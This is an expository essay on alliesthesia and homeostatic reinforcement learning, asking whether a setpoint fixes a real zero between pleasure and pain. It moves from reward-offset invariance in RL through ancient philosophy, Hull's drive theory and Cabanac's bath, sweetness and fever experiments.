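# Alliesthesia, homeostatic reinforcement learning and the zero point of pleasure and pain

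## What it means to ask where zero lies between pleasure and pain

The same cool bath water feels pleasant to the hand of someone who has overheated and unpleasant to the hand of someone whose body is chilled. The physiologist Michel Cabanac coined the word *alliesthesia* for this change in a stimulus's pleasantness with the internal state of the body. Cabanac (1979) wrote in *Sensory pleasure* that warmth pleases a person whose body is too cold and cold pleases a person whose body is too warm. The effect also occurs with chemical and mechanical stimuli.

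In the example, the same water feels good to an overheated body and bad to a chilled one, so there should be a state in between where it feels neither good nor bad. A natural guess is that this state is normal body temperature, which would mean that the body's own regulation marks a zero between pleasure and displeasure. This guess is hard to assess, partly because the main mathematical theory of these effects, homeostatic reinforcement learning, takes its notion of reward from a branch of computer science in which zero often has no significance.

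### Setpoints and valence

*Homeostasis* is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature or the concentration of salt in the blood within narrow limits. A *setpoint* is the value around which the body regulates such a quantity, like the temperature set on a thermostat. For the core of the human body, it is about 37 °C. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* illustrates the idea with a core temperature of 37.5 °C. In a healthy person, that is half a degree too warm, and a warm object on the skin feels unpleasant. If a fever has raised the setpoint to 38 °C, the same core temperature is half a degree too cold, and the warm object feels pleasant. The error, which is the actual temperature minus the setpoint, is positive in the healthy person and negative in the person with a fever.

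But core temperature is only part of the relevant internal state, so describing that state with a single number is already a simplification. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* cites evidence that warming or cooling one part of the skin can feel pleasant or unpleasant while core temperature stays normal.

*Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. It has a sign (pleasant or unpleasant) and a size. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, adds that valence belongs to passing states and changes over time. When someone stubs a toe, for example, the pain rises sharply and then subsides to the baseline. Valence also differs from sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) points out that people may sometimes enjoy a typically pleasant taste or touch less, or not at all, while its sensory quality and intensity stay much the same. Similarly,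 the water in the hand bath can feel just as cool to someone who likes it as to someone who doesn't.

The *zero point* of a scale of valence is the point that separates good from bad, whatever its number. Williams describes a questionnaire on which 1 stands for "very unhappy", 4 for "neither happy nor unhappy" and 7 for "very happy". The zero point of that scale is 4, and relabelling the answers from −3 to +3 would not change how happy anybody is. The important question is whether the zero point marks a real boundary between good and bad.

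Pleasure and displeasure may also have separate scales. Williams notes that neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain encodes them along one dimension with a zero in it or along two. If there are two, each has its own zero, where that feeling is absent. But a mixed experience, such as a good meal eaten with a headache, then has no overall sign until someone decides how much pleasure offsets a given amount of displeasure. The zero point for the total would depend on that decision.

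### Reward, liking and wanting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the *reward*. Its task is to accumulate as much reward as possible over time. This definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

Here *reward* always means the training number. Other fields use the word differently. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008), for example, notes that people often call a pleasant stimulus a reward, but says the actual reward lies in active processes of the brain.

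Timing is another reason to distinguish the reward number from felt pleasure. In a common form of training, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust a neural network's internal weights only after the network has processed an input and produced an output. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin concludes that such a reward cannot be a good or bad experience of that input, since it comes too late to affect how the network processes it. Butlin acknowledges that the argument has limits, since some systems can connect earlier rewards with what they observed and did, which lets a reward influence their next action. Even so, a negative reward is not by itself evidence of an unpleasant experience.

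In animals, the corresponding distinction is between *liking*, the pleasure taken in a thing, and *wanting*, the motivation to get it. The two usually occur together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that they depend on partly different brain processes. On his account, the mesolimbic dopamine system drives wanting, while liking requires small "hotspots" in which opioid signalling plays a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that most of the evidence comes from rodents, so researchers have to infer pleasure from expression and behaviour.

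*Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* reports an experiment that separates wanting food from liking it in rats. The experimenters used a permanently implanted probe to cool or heat the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate temperature and feeding. Cooling made rats eat, but heating did not. Neither treatment changed the facial reactions by which rats show that they like or dislike a taste, even in the animals that ate. If those reactions are a fair guide to pleasure, cooling changed how much the rats wanted food but not how much they liked it.

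Researchers looking for a zero point can observe choice most easily. If an animal neither approaches nor avoids something, it has shown a zero point of motivation, but researchers need a further argument to show that this is also the zero point between pleasure and pain.

### Why a constant added to every reward changes nothing

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does better to take the shorter route. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, discounting also keeps the total finite when the task never ends.

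The *prediction error* is the reward received plus the reward now expected to follow, minus the reward expected before. Many learning methods adjust the agent's expectations to reduce this error.

Suppose an agent must choose between the same two options repeatedly, forever. The first option gives a reward of +1 each time and the second gives 0. A second agent has the same options, but its rewards are −9 and −10. Both agents do best by always choosing the first option, even though, if reward were pleasure, the first agent would never have a bad moment and the second would never have a good one.

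The proof is short. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The value V of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it can be expected to bring:

V = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Add a constant c to every reward, and the value becomes

V′ = (R₁ + c) + γ(R₂ + c) + γ²(R₃ + c) + …

  = V + c(1 + γ + γ² + …)

  = V + c/(1 − γ)

The last term does not depend on the policy, so every policy's value changes by the same amount, and the order of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same. In the example c is −10. With γ = 0.9, always taking the better option has a value of 10 under the first set of rewards and −90 under the second. Always taking the worse option gives 0 and −100. Alternating between the two options, starting with the better one, gives about 5.3 and −94.7. The order and gaps are also the same under both sets of rewards if one drops discounting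 and ranks policies by their average reward per step, because every average then changes by c.

The prediction error also stays the same, provided the agent's expectations have shifted along with the rewards. The reward adds c, the expectation of what follows adds γc/(1 − γ), and the earlier expectation subtracts c/(1 − γ), so the changes sum to zero.

The result doesn't hold when the agent can end the task. An agent that loses 9 or 10 on every step does best to end the task immediately, while one that can gain 1 on every step does best to continue.

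Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Centering* that standard reinforcement learning methods perform much worse when a constant is added to every reward, even in tasks that never end. In their example, three states follow one another in a cycle, with a reward of 3 for one transition and 0 for the others. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent has to learn the common offset of 100, which plays no part in choosing actions, while still distinguishing differences of about 1 or 2 between the states. Subtracting the average reward from each reward removes this difficulty.

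So two agents whose rewards differ only by a constant c can behave differently while they are still learning. The difference comes from the agents' starting estimates, which programmers commonly set to 0, so it does not restore a meaning to zero reward. If an agent keeps its estimates in a simple table and the programmer also shifts the starting estimates by c/(1 − γ), then by the calculation above, every prediction error is the same as before, and so is every step of learning.

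Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Unlike adding a constant, though, it does not move the zero, so it cannot turn gains into losses. A reward of +1 may become +5, for example, but not −9.

### Two kinds of thermometer

The zero of a temperature scale can be chosen for convenience or set by physics. Celsius puts its zero near the freezing point of water at ordinary pressure, which is useful in daily life, but the freezing point of another substance would also have worked. The kelvin scale has degrees of the same size, but its zero is at −273.15 °C, the lower limit of temperature for any substance.

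Which statements make sense depends on where a scale puts zero. The difference between 10 °C and 20 °C is ten units in both Celsius and kelvin. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because in kelvin the temperatures are 293.15 and 283.15, a ratio of about 1.04. "Below zero" in Celsius means below the freezing point of water, which has no special significance for heat in general.

Reward in an unending task is like temperature in Celsius. We can compare differences, but we can't predict what the agent will do from whether a reward is positive or negative. If valence worked the same way, we could say that one afternoon was worse than another, but it would be meaningless to call either of them bad. Hardly anybody believes this about their own pain. But they reject it because of how pain feels, and we can't identify from that feeling alone anything in the body or the mathematics that puts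 the zero where it seems to be.

### What "non-arbitrary" could mean

A zero can fail to be arbitrary in several ways, and arguments about valence slide easily from one to another.

The weakest requirement is that the zero be *independent of notation*, meaning that it does not depend on how an observer writes the numbers. Absolute zero and zero distance from a setpoint both meet this requirement, but the zero of reward in an unending task does not. In the setpoint case, a core temperature of 37.5 °C and a setpoint of 37 °C become 310.65 and 310.15 in kelvin, and the body is half a degree too warm on both scales.

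However, independence of notation is a weak requirement. Absolute zero meets it but is useless as a reference point for an animal's comfort, because the animal dies long before it gets that cold. A stronger requirement is that the zero be *intrinsic to the system*, meaning that the system's own organisation fixes it and nobody could move it without changing the system. A thermostat set to 20 °C is hard to classify, because the device makes the comparison with 20 °C and acts on it, but a householder chose the figure and can change it. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, raises the same worry about existing theories of valence, arguing that their reference point is a goal or setpoint picked by the person building the model. Balduzzi instead proposes measuring valence relative to the state in which a system can no longer respond to anything,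 which is roughly death. This is a hypothesis, supported so far only by a simulation of a simple body.

The remaining requirement is that the zero coincides with what feels neutral. A mechanism might have a definite zero that does not feel neutral. It is also possible to identify a zero that feels neutral without knowing what mechanism produces it. For example, an overheated person with a hand in cool water already feels pleasure while the body is still too warm. A cheerful person may feel mildly well for hours with nothing in the body out of range. It is unclear whether the requirement applies to artificial agents at all. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 paper on language models, reports a zero point between good and bad experiences, but the wellbeing it measures is functional, and the models may not be conscious.

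A setpoint defines a zero for the distance between the body's present state and the state that its regulation maintains. Treating this as a zero of valence requires a further argument. The same argument is needed when an engineer gives an artificial agent a setpoint and derives its rewards from it. The agent may then have its own boundary between good and bad, or it may only have another number whose zero someone could move by adding a constant.

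## Pleasure as the repair of a lack, from Plato to Clark Hull

The idea that pleasure comes from restoring the body to its proper state is far older than the concept of a setpoint. Greek philosophers debated it in the fourth and early third centuries BC and disagreed about what a person feels when the body needs no restoring. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of learning on a similar idea, and within about ten years experimenters had found several results that were hard to explain with it.

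### Plato's neutral state

In Plato's *Philebus* (translated in 1925), Socrates describes a healthy living body as a kind of harmony. An animal feels pain when the harmony breaks up and pleasure when it returns to its natural state. Hunger disrupts the harmony and thirst dries the body out, so both are painful, and filling the body again by eating or drinking is pleasant. Too much heat or cold also hurts, and cooling down or warming up again is pleasant. Socrates' companion Protarchus agrees that an animal undergoing neither disruption nor restoration must feel neither pleasure nor pain.

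On this account, valence is zero when the body is at rest in its natural state. Philosophers who think that everything is always in flux object, according to Socrates, that no body is ever at rest. He answers that people don't notice most of what happens inside them, such as growth, and that only large changes cause pleasure or pain, so the zero is a range of small, unfelt changes.

Cheng (2018), in *Natural, Neutral, and Hedonic States in Plato*, argues that the natural state, the healthy condition that restoration aims at, partly overlaps with the neutral state, in which one feels neither pleasure nor pain. Some readers since antiquity have equated the two, while others have separated them completely, taking the natural state to be an ideal that no mortal reaches. In Cheng's view, a healthy body can be in its natural state and feel nothing, but a slowly deteriorating body also feels nothing,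 as does a corpse. If Cheng is right, a neutral feeling does not prove that the body is in its natural state. Cheng also points out that in another dialogue, the *Timaeus*, the natural state usually belongs to a single organ, such as the tongue, so one part of the body can be in its natural state while another is not.

Hunger raises a further difficulty, because Socrates says that a man who is empty but sure of being fed is pained by his emptiness even while he enjoys the prospect of food. This ties pain to a state, whereas the original account tied it to a process. Modern theorists separate the two ideas. On the *level reading*, valence depends on the present distance from the setpoint. On the *change reading*, it depends on movement towards or away from the setpoint. Someone who has been equally hungry for an hour is in pain on the level reading but feels neither pleasure nor pain on the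 change reading.

Plato's *Republic* (translated in 1930) argues that the state between pleasure and pain is neutral, even though people often call it pleasant. Sick people say that nothing is sweeter than health, although they didn't notice this before they fell ill. People in severe pain say that nothing is more pleasant than its end. But when a delight ends, the same calm seems painful. Socrates concludes that a state which is neither pleasure nor pain cannot be both, so it must seem pleasant or painful only by contrast. He compares people who call this state pleasant to someone who is carried from the bottom of a space to the middle and believes he has reached the top because he has never seen it. He also compares them to people who have never seen white and compare grey with black.

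The argument requires people to be mistaken about whether they feel pleasure. This is hard to accept if a pleasure is just something that feels good, and in the *Philebus* Socrates himself grants that anyone who feels pleasure at all really feels it. It is safer to conclude only that people's reports about the calm after pain are poor evidence of where zero lies, because they depend on what people are comparing the calm with.

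### Aristotle's objection

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thinks that the restoration theory was a generalisation from eating. People who have lacked food feel pain first and then enjoy filling up. But the pleasures of learning and smell, and those of many sights, sounds, memories and hopes, don't need an earlier pain, and Aristotle asks what lack they could repair. He also argues that filling up happens in the body, but the body is not what feels the pleasure, so filling up and pleasure are different things even if they occur together.

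Plato had already conceded part of this in the *Republic*, where Socrates says that pleasant smells become intense suddenly, with no pain before or after them. A defender of the restoration theory can reply that a smell fills an unfelt lack. That reply is consistent, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If the only evidence for the lack is that filling it was pleasant, no pleasure could count against the theory.

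Learning is a weaker example for Aristotle than smells and sights, which are harder to explain as the repair of a lack. Plato treats ignorance as an emptiness of the soul, and Warren (2010) notes that Plato often describes progress towards knowledge as difficult and painful.

If a healthy, well-fed person can enjoy a smell, as Aristotle's objection implies, then valence can be above zero even when the body has nothing to repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that pleasure is the unimpeded conduct of an activity. On that view, a body in good order can feel pleasure for as long as it is active.

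### Epicurus puts the restored state at the top

Epicurus, who taught in Athens a generation after Aristotle, agreed with Plato that hunger and thirst are pains and that removing them is pleasant. Unlike Plato, he considered the restored state the height of pleasure. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated in 1925), preserves his maxim: "The magnitude of pleasure reaches its limit in the removal of all pain." In a letter in the same work, Epicurus writes that bread and water give a hungry person the highest possible pleasure.

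Torquatus, a character in Book I of Cicero's *De Finibus* (translated in 1931), argues that the complete removal of pain is a pleasure, because relief from hunger or thirst gratifies us and everything that gratifies is a pleasure. Epicurus therefore denied that there is a neutral state between pleasure and pain. He held that anyone conscious of his condition must feel one or the other, and that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary in kind but cannot increase.

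The weak step is the move from *becoming* free of pain to *being* free of it. Plato could accept that becoming free of pain is pleasant and still deny that the pleasure continues afterwards. In Book II of *De Finibus*, Cicero asks whether a thirsty man has the same pleasure while drinking as he has once his thirst is gone. Torquatus answers that quenching thirst is a pleasure "in motion" and that having quenched it is a stable pleasure. Cicero then asks whether a man who isn't thirsty and mixes wine for someone else enjoys the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Cicero thinks that many people are neither rejoicing nor suffering, while Torquatus insists that everyone free from pain has the greatest pleasure. Neither offers evidence that would persuade the other.

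The difference is easiest to see by following one person through a drink of water:

| | Growing thirsty | Drinking | Thirst quenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | pain | pleasure, mixed with pain while thirst remains | neither |
| Epicurus, in Cicero | pain | pleasure in motion | stable pleasure, the greatest there is |

Plato and Epicurus disagree about how the states rank as well as about which of them is neutral, so moving the zero point would not reconcile them. Plato might give drinking a value of +2 and the quenched state a value of 0. Adding 5 to every value gives 7 and 5, and drinking still ranks higher. For Epicurus, nothing is better than the quenched state.

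Epicurus's theory also seems to put the point where pleasure and pain cancel out before complete repair. According to Diogenes Laertius, Epicurus held that a long illness can involve more pleasure than pain in the flesh, which would mean that the total can be positive while the body is still ill.

### From the internal environment to drive

Neither side could measure the natural state, but physiologists later made that possible. In the nineteenth century Claude Bernard argued that the cells of a complex animal live in the animal's own fluids, such as blood and lymph, rather than in the outside world. He called these fluids the *internal environment* and thought that keeping them constant allows an animal to live freely in changing surroundings. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon named this regulation *homeostasis*. When a body gets cold, for example, the blood vessels near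 its skin narrow and its muscles shiver. Physiologists could now describe Plato's harmony as a set of quantities they could measure in a laboratory, such as temperature and blood sugar.

This work did not explain how an animal learns which actions will remedy a lack. Hull offered an explanation in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). A *need* is a lack of something the body requires, such as food or water. It produces a *drive*, which Dewey (2007) describes as an uncomfortable state of arousal that powers behaviour. A response is *reinforced*, or strengthened, when it comes shortly before a fall in need or drive.

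In 1943 Hull wavered over whether reinforcement requires the need itself to fall or only the sensation of it. His 1949 restatement, *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, uses the second version. Under this version, a response becomes more likely if it occurs close in time to a stimulus and to a "diminution in the receptor discharge characteristic of a need". For example, if a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food that weakens its hunger signals, it becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it sees it.

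This definition is attractive because it avoids circularity. If a psychologist defines a reinforcer as whatever an animal will work for, the claim that animals work for reinforcers is true by definition. Hull's theory lets an experimenter identify a need without observing what the animal works for, for instance by counting the hours since its last meal. The experimenter can then predict that food will reinforce a hungry rat's behaviour and water a thirsty rat's. Homeostatic reinforcement learning later used this part of Hull's theory to define reward.

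Hull also gave a formula for how strongly an animal tends to perform a learned response:

E = D × V × K × J × H

D is the drive, V depends on the intensity of the stimulus, and K increases with the amount of food. J gets smaller the longer the food is delayed. H is the strength of the habit, which grows towards 1 with the number of reinforced trials.

Because the formula multiplies these quantities, moving the zero point of drive changes the theory's predictions, unlike moving the zero point of reward in an unending task. If D is 0, then E is 0 and the animal does nothing, however strong the habit. If D is 2 and the other four terms multiply to 0.5, then E is 1. If we added 10 to every value of D and kept the other terms the same, a rat with no drive would respond with a strength of 5 instead of 0.

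But this is a zero of motivation, and Hull's postulates don't mention pleasure. Nor does his drive measure how badly off the animal is. Drive for food peaks after about 59 hours without eating, then falls to the threshold for responding by about 100 hours. Hull attributed the fall to weakness from starvation. A rat that has gone 100 hours without food therefore has less drive than one that has gone 59 hours, even though its need is greater.

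### Saccharin, brain stimulation and food in the stomach

Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no calories. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested hungry rats in a maze with a saccharin solution on one side and water on the other. The rats learned to go to the saccharin, although it did nothing to make up for their lack of food.

One reply available within Hull's theory is that sweetness is a learned reinforcer, since a stimulus that regularly accompanies reinforcement can become reinforcing itself, and young rats taste sweetness in their mother's milk. But a learned reinforcer should lose its power once food stops following it, and Sheffield and Roby argued that hungry rats keep responding to saccharin. They concluded that the taste itself was reinforcing.

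*Conditioned Hypoglycemia*, a thesis on rats' responses to sweet tastes, reports that drinking saccharin lowered their blood sugar. The effect disappeared after long access to saccharin but not after long access to glucose, which suggests that the body had learned to prepare for sugar. This doesn't obviously help Hull's theory. Lower blood sugar seems to increase a hungry animal's need, yet saccharin would still be reinforcing its behaviour.

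The rats given saccharin were hungry, but in 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found reinforcement with no identifiable need. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and connected them to a lever that delivered a small electric current when pressed. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the forebrain, spent most of their time pressing the lever. They largely stopped when the experimenters switched off the current.

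A defender of drive reduction could suppose that the current directly weakened some drive signal, since Hull's 1949 wording requires only that the signal fall. But unless somebody can measure that signal separately, the argument is circular again, because the only reason to think a drive fell is that the rat kept pressing. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the rats felt pleasure, because pressing a lever is evidence of wanting but not necessarily of liking.

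In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen tried the opposite of the saccharin experiment, supplying food without its taste. They fitted hungry rats with stomach tubes and trained them in a T-shaped maze. A rat received milk through the tube if it chose the correct side and salt solution if it chose the other. Other rats drank the milk. The rats fed through the tube learned to choose the milk side, as Hull would predict, but the rats that drank the milk learned faster.

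People often cite this result against drive reduction. It shows that the mouth contributes to reinforcement, but it is weaker evidence against drive reduction than the saccharin result. Miller and Kessen, with Mitchell Berkun, also measured how much milk rats drank after an earlier feed, and found that milk taken by mouth reduced later drinking more than the same amount put into the stomach. So milk by mouth may have been the stronger reinforcer because it reduced hunger more. Delay also matters, because milk put into the stomach takes time to relieve a shortage, and in Hull's formula delay weakens responding.

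Later work confirmed that food in the stomach can affect learning. Sclafani (2016) describes an experiment, published in 1968, in which Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then immediately put liquid food into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer the flavour that had preceded the food. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) suggests combining these findings by assuming that the animal uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce its need.

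The saccharin result remains the hardest of these for Hull's original idea to explain, because a taste can reinforce behaviour without repairing any lack. Any theory that keeps drive reduction has to explain why taste matters so much.

### Young on taste and need

The psychologist Paul Thomas Young had been studying that question in rats since the 1920s. In a 1957 review he proposed that animals learn to choose foods they like rather than foods they need. Berridge (2014), in *P. T. Young and the Hedonic Control of Eating*, explains that Young thought need can still affect eating indirectly, by changing how much an animal likes a taste. Palatability therefore depends on both the food and the state of the body.

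In one of Young's examples, rats chose between sucrose, which they normally prefer, and casein, a milk protein. Rats kept on a diet so short of protein that they became ill still chose sucrose in the familiar test. But when the same rats had to run down one arm of a new Y-shaped maze for sucrose or the other for casein, they quickly came to prefer casein. Young concluded that the old preference had become a habit, and that the rats' need affected their choice only when they had to form a new habit.

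The rats had the same deficiency in both tests but chose differently, which makes it hard to infer an animal's state from its choices. It is also unclear whether casein had come to taste better to them. They might have learned that they felt less ill after eating it, and so wanted it more without liking its taste any more than before.

Young gave a second example in which need changes the value of a taste. Rats usually prefer tap water to distilled water, but thirsty rats drink the two equally. He thought thirst had made both so palatable that the small difference between them no longer mattered. Berridge regards this as a case of alliesthesia, and Young's general view as an early version of the idea. A simpler explanation is that very thirsty rats are not selective about the water they drink.

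Young had also studied whether pleasantness and unpleasantness lie on one scale, a question that is still unsettled. For his doctorate, completed in 1918, he gave people mixtures of tastes, such as sour and bitter, and asked them to rate the pleasantness and unpleasantness together. Whenever unpleasantness went up, pleasantness went down correspondingly, so he concluded that there was one scale. On a single scale, a taste that keeps getting less pleasant must pass through zero and become unpleasant. Berridge and Harvey Grill later concluded the opposite from rats' facial and bodily reactions to tastes. If there are two scales, a full stomach could take away the pleasure of sugar without making it unpleasant. Young's preference tests with rats could not distinguish these possibilities, because a rat that turns away from sucrose may dislike it or may like something else more.

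## Cabanac's experiments on temperature, sweetness and fever, 1968–1992

Young had to infer from rats' choices that bodily need changes how pleasant a taste is. Michel Cabanac, a French physiologist who later moved to Laval University in Quebec, studied people, who can rate a sensation directly. In a 1971 article in *Science*, *Physiological role of pleasure*, he named the effect alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". An experimenter demonstrating the effect has to keep the stimulus the same, change the state of the body, and find that the pleasantness changes.

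*Positive* and *negative* alliesthesia refer to the direction of the change in pleasantness. If a smell goes from very unpleasant to slightly unpleasant, that is positive alliesthesia, even though the smell never becomes pleasant. Alliesthesia is therefore evidence of a zero point only if the ratings cross from one side of indifference to the other, so Cabanac's rating scale is as important as the baths he used.

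### The hand in the water

*Thermal Comfort*, a chapter in ASHRAE's handbook for heating and air-conditioning engineers, describes an early version of the experiment, which Jean Chatonnet and Cabanac published in 1965. People put a hand in water between about 30 and 38 °C for 30 seconds. They found the cooler water pleasant and the warmer water very unpleasant when they were overheated, and the reverse when they were chilled.

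In the version that Cabanac reported in 1971, the subject sat in a large, stirred bath that cooled or warmed the whole body to a chosen core temperature, measured with a rectal thermometer. The subject then put the left hand into separate water at another temperature for 30 seconds and rated how it felt, from −2 (very unpleasant) through 0 (indifferent) to +2 (very pleasant). Repeating this with water at many temperatures gave a curve of pleasantness at that core temperature. Cabanac then changed the temperature of the large bath and obtained a second curve.

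When the subject was chilled, with a rectal temperature of about 36.3 to 36.6 °C, cool water on the hand was unpleasant and warm water was pleasant, so the curve rose through zero as the water got warmer. When the subject was warmed, at about 37.1 to 37.5 °C, cool water was pleasant and warm water was unpleasant, so the curve fell through zero. In the 1965 experiment, both crossings must have been between 30 and 38 °C, because the cooler and warmer water had opposite signs in each state.

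These crossings are the water temperatures that feel neutral to a body in a given state. The setpoint hypothesis is about core temperature: water at 38 °C, for example, should feel neutral when core temperature is normal. The two curves show only that the sign reverses somewhere between core temperatures of 36.6 °C and 37.1 °C. Normal core temperature lies in that range, but the curves don't show that the reversal happens exactly there.

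A simple formula shows how the two questions fit together. It is an illustration and not Cabanac's own equation. Let C be core temperature, S the setpoint, W the temperature of the water and N the temperature at which water neither warms nor cools the hand. The pleasantness P of the water is then

P = −k × (C − S) × (W − N)

where k is a positive number for the person's sensitivity. Suppose that S is 37 °C and N is 34 °C, and the hand goes into water at 40 °C. For a chilled person with a core temperature of 36.5 °C, P is −k × (−0.5) × 6, or +3k, so the water is pleasant. For a person at 37.5 °C, P is −3k. At exactly 37 °C, P is 0 whatever the temperature of the water.

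The formula contains two reference temperatures, only one of which comes from the body's regulation. Pleasantness is zero when the body has no temperature error to correct or when the water does nothing to correct one. The formula fails at the extremes, where it predicts that scalding water would feel pleasant to anyone cold enough. ASHRAE lists skin temperatures above 45 °C and below 18 °C as painful, and Cabanac noted in his 1979 review that stimuli give pleasure only within a narrow range of intensity.

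Thirty seconds in the water was too short to warm the chilled subject's body appreciably. Even if the hand absorbed heat at 50 watts, a generous estimate, it would gain 1,500 joules in that time, whereas warming a 70-kilogram body by 1 °C takes roughly 245,000 joules. The water would raise average body temperature by about 0.006 °C. So the subject's pleasure cannot have been a response to getting warmer inside, which suggests that the nervous system treats warm skin as a sign of something that would help warm the body.

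### Sugar and the smell of oranges

Cabanac ran similar experiments with food. Subjects who had not eaten repeatedly tasted and rated a sugar solution. The sweetness stayed pleasant if they spat each sample out, but if they swallowed the samples, their ratings fell until the same solution became unpleasant.

The subjects who spat the sugar out served as a control. They tasted the same solution as often as the subjects who swallowed it, yet the sugar lost its appeal only for those who swallowed. Boredom and taste fatigue therefore cannot explain the change, which must have come from something that happened after swallowing.

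In the companion experiment, a fasting subject found the smell of oranges pleasant. After drinking 100 g of glucose in water, the subject rated the same smell lower and lower until it was unpleasant. People who eat one food usually find it less pleasant afterwards while still enjoying others, an effect that Barbara Rolls and her colleagues named *sensory-specific satiety* in 1981. Glucose doesn't smell of oranges and the subject had eaten none, which helps to rule out this effect and makes the change better evidence that the general state of the body affects the pleasure of food smells.

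The sugar and orange experiments are weaker than the bath experiments in one respect. A thermometer can show how far a person is from 37 °C, but nobody has a comparable number for how far a person is from being properly fed. Cabanac and his colleagues later proposed a setpoint for body weight to fill this gap. In the sugar and orange experiments, "hungry" and "full" mean only before and after a drink, and the moment at which the rating crosses zero cannot be matched to any known value of a regulated quantity.

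Addison's disease, an adrenal disorder, is a clearer example involving food. The body loses salt, and patients come to like salty tastes more. The deficiency is definite, and a doctor can detect it without asking patients what they enjoy.

### Fever

In the bath experiment, the chilled and warmed subjects differed both in core temperature and in how far it was from the setpoint. Pleasantness might therefore depend on core temperature itself, with warmth pleasant below some fixed value, or on the difference between core temperature and the setpoint. In a healthy person, these two quantities rise and fall together. Fever makes it possible to tell which one matters because it raises the setpoint, which changes the difference at any given core temperature.

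Cabanac injected a vaccine that causes fever and repeated the hand test. Warm water became pleasant at a core temperature that would have made it unpleasant to a healthy person. He then gave aspirin, which lowers the defended temperature of someone with a fever but has little effect on a healthy person's. The following table shows what each hypothesis predicts for warm water on the hand, using round figures that include the fever example from *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change*.

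| State | Core temperature | Defended temperature | Error | If core temperature decides | If the error decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled | 36.5 °C | 37 °C | −0.5 | pleasant | pleasant |
| Overheated | 37.5 °C | 37 °C | +0.5 | unpleasant | unpleasant |
| Fever rising | 37.5 °C | 38 °C | −0.5 | unpleasant | pleasant |
| Fever, soon after aspirin | 38 °C | 37 °C | +1 | unpleasant | unpleasant |

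The hypotheses disagree only on the third row, where the ratings supported the error hypothesis. The aspirin row doesn't distinguish between them by itself, but it makes the sequence more informative, because warmth should turn from pleasant to unpleasant as the fever breaks, before core temperature has had time to fall. People with ordinary fevers behave this way, shivering under blankets while their temperature is climbing and throwing them off when it is about to fall.

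A person whose fever is rising shivers and has pale, cold skin, and their body temperature goes up. An observer can detect all of this without asking how anything feels. These signs keep the argument from being circular, because they are evidence for a higher setpoint that doesn't depend on warmth having become pleasant.

Blood vessels near the surface of the body narrow as a fever rises, which cools the skin. A warm object might therefore feel good because the skin is cold, regardless of how the brain is regulating core temperature. A stirred bath reduces this problem by keeping the skin close to the temperature of the water, but illness could still affect people's judgement of comfort in other ways.

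Nitrous oxide has roughly the opposite effect to fever. Cabanac, Brondel and Cabanac (2020), in *Alliesthesia. Up-date of the Word and Concept*, cite work in which the gas lowered the temperature that rats defended, and the rats then preferred a lower skin temperature. If preference follows the setpoint both up and down, feeling ill is a less likely explanation for the change in preference during fever. The rats showed only a preference, though, which may not reflect pleasure.

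Cabanac's fever experiment is the most informative about the zero point. An injection that changed the body's regulation of temperature shifted the core temperature at which warmth stops being pleasant. Neither the subject nor the experimenter can shift it by relabelling the scale. Both results are what one would expect if the zero point is intrinsic to the system.

### From single subjects to groups

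Each figure Cabanac published in *Science* shows one person's ratings. The figures illustrate the effect clearly, but they can't show how much people differ or whether the person in each one was typical.

Other researchers obtained the basic result with groups of subjects. George Mower reported in 1976 that people's internal temperature affected how pleasant they rated warm and cold stimuli, but not how warm or cold they rated them. Mower's result matters for Cabanac's interpretation, since the chilled subject might otherwise have liked warm water only because it felt different. Cabanac (1992), in *What is sensation?*, also cites a 1981 study by Attia and Engel, who found that the response did not depend on which area of skin they stimulated.

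In the much more recent study *No evidence of higher peak heat tolerance in the afternoon*, people did light work in heat that their bodies could not fully shed, and rated their discomfort from 1 (comfortable) to 10 (extremely uncomfortable). Discomfort rose linearly with core temperature, by about four points per degree, starting from approximately the core temperature that people had when they began exercising. This starting temperature was 0.23 °C higher in the afternoon than in the morning.

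Body temperature is normally higher in the afternoon, so this looks like a small daily version of the fever result, in which the boundary of discomfort moves with the temperature the body maintains. Alternatively, people may have compared each moment with how they felt at the start, in which case any starting temperature would have served as the zero. The scale is also one-sided, because a rating of 1 ("comfortable") does not distinguish someone who feels nothing in particular from someone who is enjoying the warmth.

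In the same study, one participant's discomfort rose so steeply in the morning session that the slope lay seven standard deviations above the mean. Excluding that value lowers the average morning slope from 4.1 to 3.3 points per degree and makes the difference between morning and afternoon statistically significant.

### Predicting the preferred temperature

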